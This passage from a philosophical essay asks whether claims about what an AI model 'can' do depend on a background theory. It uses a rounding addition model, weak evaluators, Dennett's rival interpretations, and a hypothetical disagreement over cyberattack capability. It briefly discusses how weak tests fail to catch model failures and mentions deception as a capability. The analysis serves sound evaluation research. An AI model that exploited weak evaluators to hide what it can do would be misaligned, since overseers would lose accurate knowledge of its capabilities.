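| What the evaluator requires | Chance of accepting perfect addition | Chance of accepting the model | Difference |
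|---|---|---|---|
| One random sum right | 100% | 55% | 0.45 |
| Ten random sums all right | 100% | 0.25% | 0.9975 |
| Ten random sums without carries all right | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Under the full definition, a training method is *pseudointelligent* if evaluators trained on examples of a capability usually can't tell the models the method produces from the capability itself.

This definition does not support truth-dependence, even though the model passes as an adder with one evaluator and not with another. Every number in the table is a fact about the model and the evaluator together, and a person with no theory of the model could measure it. The dependence on an evaluator also disappears if one of them asks all 8,100 sums, since a model that always passes this test adds two-digit numbers perfectly under those conditions.

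The definition is still useful as a warning against weak tests. Murty and colleagues recommend spending more on evaluation as developers spend more on models. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't consider real-world uses that differ from what the evaluators do. For example, a company whose invoices often require carrying digits would soon discover what the third evaluator missed.

### When the claim includes an interpretation

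The truth of a capability claim most plausibly depends on the background theory when the claim includes an interpretation of what the model is doing. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a success counts only if the output is best explained as directed at the task. If two explanations are equally good, there may be no fact about which outputs were attempts at the task.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) gives the best-known argument that such ties are possible. Dennett defends the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one could build a chess computer out of a huge grid of dots that change according to simple rules. An observer who treats the grid as a chess player can guess its next move in their head, while one who follows the dots has to calculate trillions of them over hundreds of thousands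 of steps. Dennett thinks patterns that allow such predictions are real.

But two patterns may fit the same behaviour. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They usually make the same predictions about her. When they don't, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can use the results to improve his account. Each treats his own mistakes as noise. Even if Brown correctly predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones may have an equally good record overall. Dennett concludes that there need not be a deeper fact that settles which account describes her real beliefs.

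The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement between Brown and Jones, because they expect different things to happen.

Dennett also mentions two people who agree exactly on how a machine will behave but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because they take it to be running different programs. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Here is a similar case for addition. Suppose that, whatever the prompt, a model gives the exact sum if the second number is odd and rounds the sum to the nearest ten if it is even. It gets 55% of the 8,100 sums right. Two testers, Asha and Ben, have the full list of answers:

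- Asha thinks the model always tries to give the exact sum and often fails. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, she should conclude that it can't add.
- Ben thinks the model adds when the second number is odd and estimates when it is even. In his view every attempt at addition succeeds, and even numbers make a sum no harder, so he concludes that it can add.

The behavioural test doesn't clearly favour either account. The model answers "70" to 28 + 38. Changing 28 to 29 leaves the answer at "70", which suggests that the model isn't attempting the exact sum, but changing 28 to 38 makes the answer "80", which suggests that it is. Looking inside the network might help. If it computes 66 and then rounds it, Ben's account looks better. If it never computes the last digit, both accounts may remain possible.

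I accept that "can add" may have no single truth value in this case, which is the closest the strong thesis comes to being right.

A claim does not depend on the theory in this way, though, if it leaves out what the model is attempting. Asha and Ben agree, for example, that the model gives the exact sum for 55% of pairs.

Ties may also be rare. Dennett does not think that every interpretation is as good as any other, since some can be defended only with far-fetched excuses. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more realist test, on which a system clearly has a pattern if a short program can translate its states into that pattern. This would rule out many strained interpretations, but Asha's and Ben's accounts are about equally simple. McCarthy compares interpretation to breaking a code, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. When a test record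 is short, more testing will usually eliminate one of the rivals. The comparison gives less reason to expect this for Asha and Ben, who already have every answer and disagree only about which ones are mistakes.

Such disagreements are probably more common for capabilities like deception, which involve beliefs and intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein mention that language models might differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. They don't assess this possibility, but note that it might then be better to ask how to revise the concepts.

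### When two adequate theories disagree

Suppose two theories of a model have passed every test so far, but one implies that the model would succeed at a new kind of cyberattack and the other implies that it would fail. Under stated conditions, the attack would either work or not, or have some definite chance of working, so at least one of the theories is wrong about this case, even if nobody can safely find out which. If truth depended on the theory, a developer who preferred the second theory could say that the model can't carry out the attack and be right, relative to that theory.

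Dennett's example doesn't show otherwise. Whether Ella kills herself is a fact that Brown and Jones would both accept, but it may be indeterminate which beliefs and desires she had.

Asha and Ben's disagreement is different because no further answer from the model could resolve it. One could say that "can add" is true relative to Ben's account and false relative to Asha's. McCarthy's rule for beliefs suggests the simpler option of asserting only what all the good accounts agree on. Both testers can say, without mentioning a theory, that the model gives exact sums when the second number is odd.

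If only one theory is adequate, whether "true relative to the adequate theory" just means "true" depends on what "adequate" means. If an adequate theory has to be right about every case the claim covers, the claim is true relative to the theory exactly when it is true, and mentioning the theory adds nothing. If the theory only has to be good enough for some purpose, a claim can be true relative to it and still be false. The theory that ranked three models correctly but underestimated their success rates is adequate for ranking, but its implications about those rates are false.

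### Two objections

One objection to any dependence on theory is that if a model has just done something, it obviously can do it. This is right about that occasion. Boylan quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who thought that if a golfer sinks a putt, it follows that he has the ability to do it. Boylan denies that this holds before the event, but once a model has answered "57", we can safely say without any theory that it was able to answer 57 on that run.

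But one success doesn't prove a generic claim. Boylan suggests that we feel torn about whether a lucky darts player has the ability to hit the bullseye because he was able to on that throw but isn't able to in general. One success can still be strong evidence for a generic claim if luck is a poor explanation, as with Claude Mythos Preview's simulated attack.

The other objection is that all science depends on theory, so saying that capability claims do is trivial. This is a fair point about how evidence depends on theory, which is also true of evidence from thermometers. But it is still worth knowing which assumptions a claim relies on, because physicists have tested their assumptions about mercury far more thoroughly than anyone has tested assumptions about a new model.

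Truth-dependence is not trivial, because most of science doesn't have it. McCarthy points out that physicists might define length by a platinum bar and later accept a better definition, which shows that they never meant only the bar. He contrasts scientific concepts like length with ones like deliberate action, which can't be more precise than the theory they belong to and may seem to vanish if we examine them too closely. "Gives the exact sum for all 8,100 pairs" is like length because it remains just as clear however closely we study the network, while "tries to add" may be more like deliberate action.

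### Why the theory is easier to overlook with people

We also rely on background theories when we say what people can do, but we rarely notice them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether she cheated or memorised questions the tutor had reused. Until then, the tutor had reasonably assumed that a student who passes such tests has learned arithmetic.

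This assumption is safer for people. As Grzankowski and colleagues note, when we meet another person we can reason from our own case, because they have a body like ours and act as we do. We also know many of the mistakes people make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude that they can't understand questions. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake, but a tester had much less reason to assume that they understood questions despite it.

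Models also fail for reasons that don't apply to people. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which has been hard for language models. A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The mistake is then more like poor eyesight than poor counting. A tester who assumed that the model reads letters as people do would wrongly conclude that it can't count.

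We have a shared idea of normal conditions for people but not for models, so speakers more often have to spell out a claim about a model before it is definite enough to be true or false. But the facts can then be easier to establish than for a person, because a tester can rerun the model with one thing changed.
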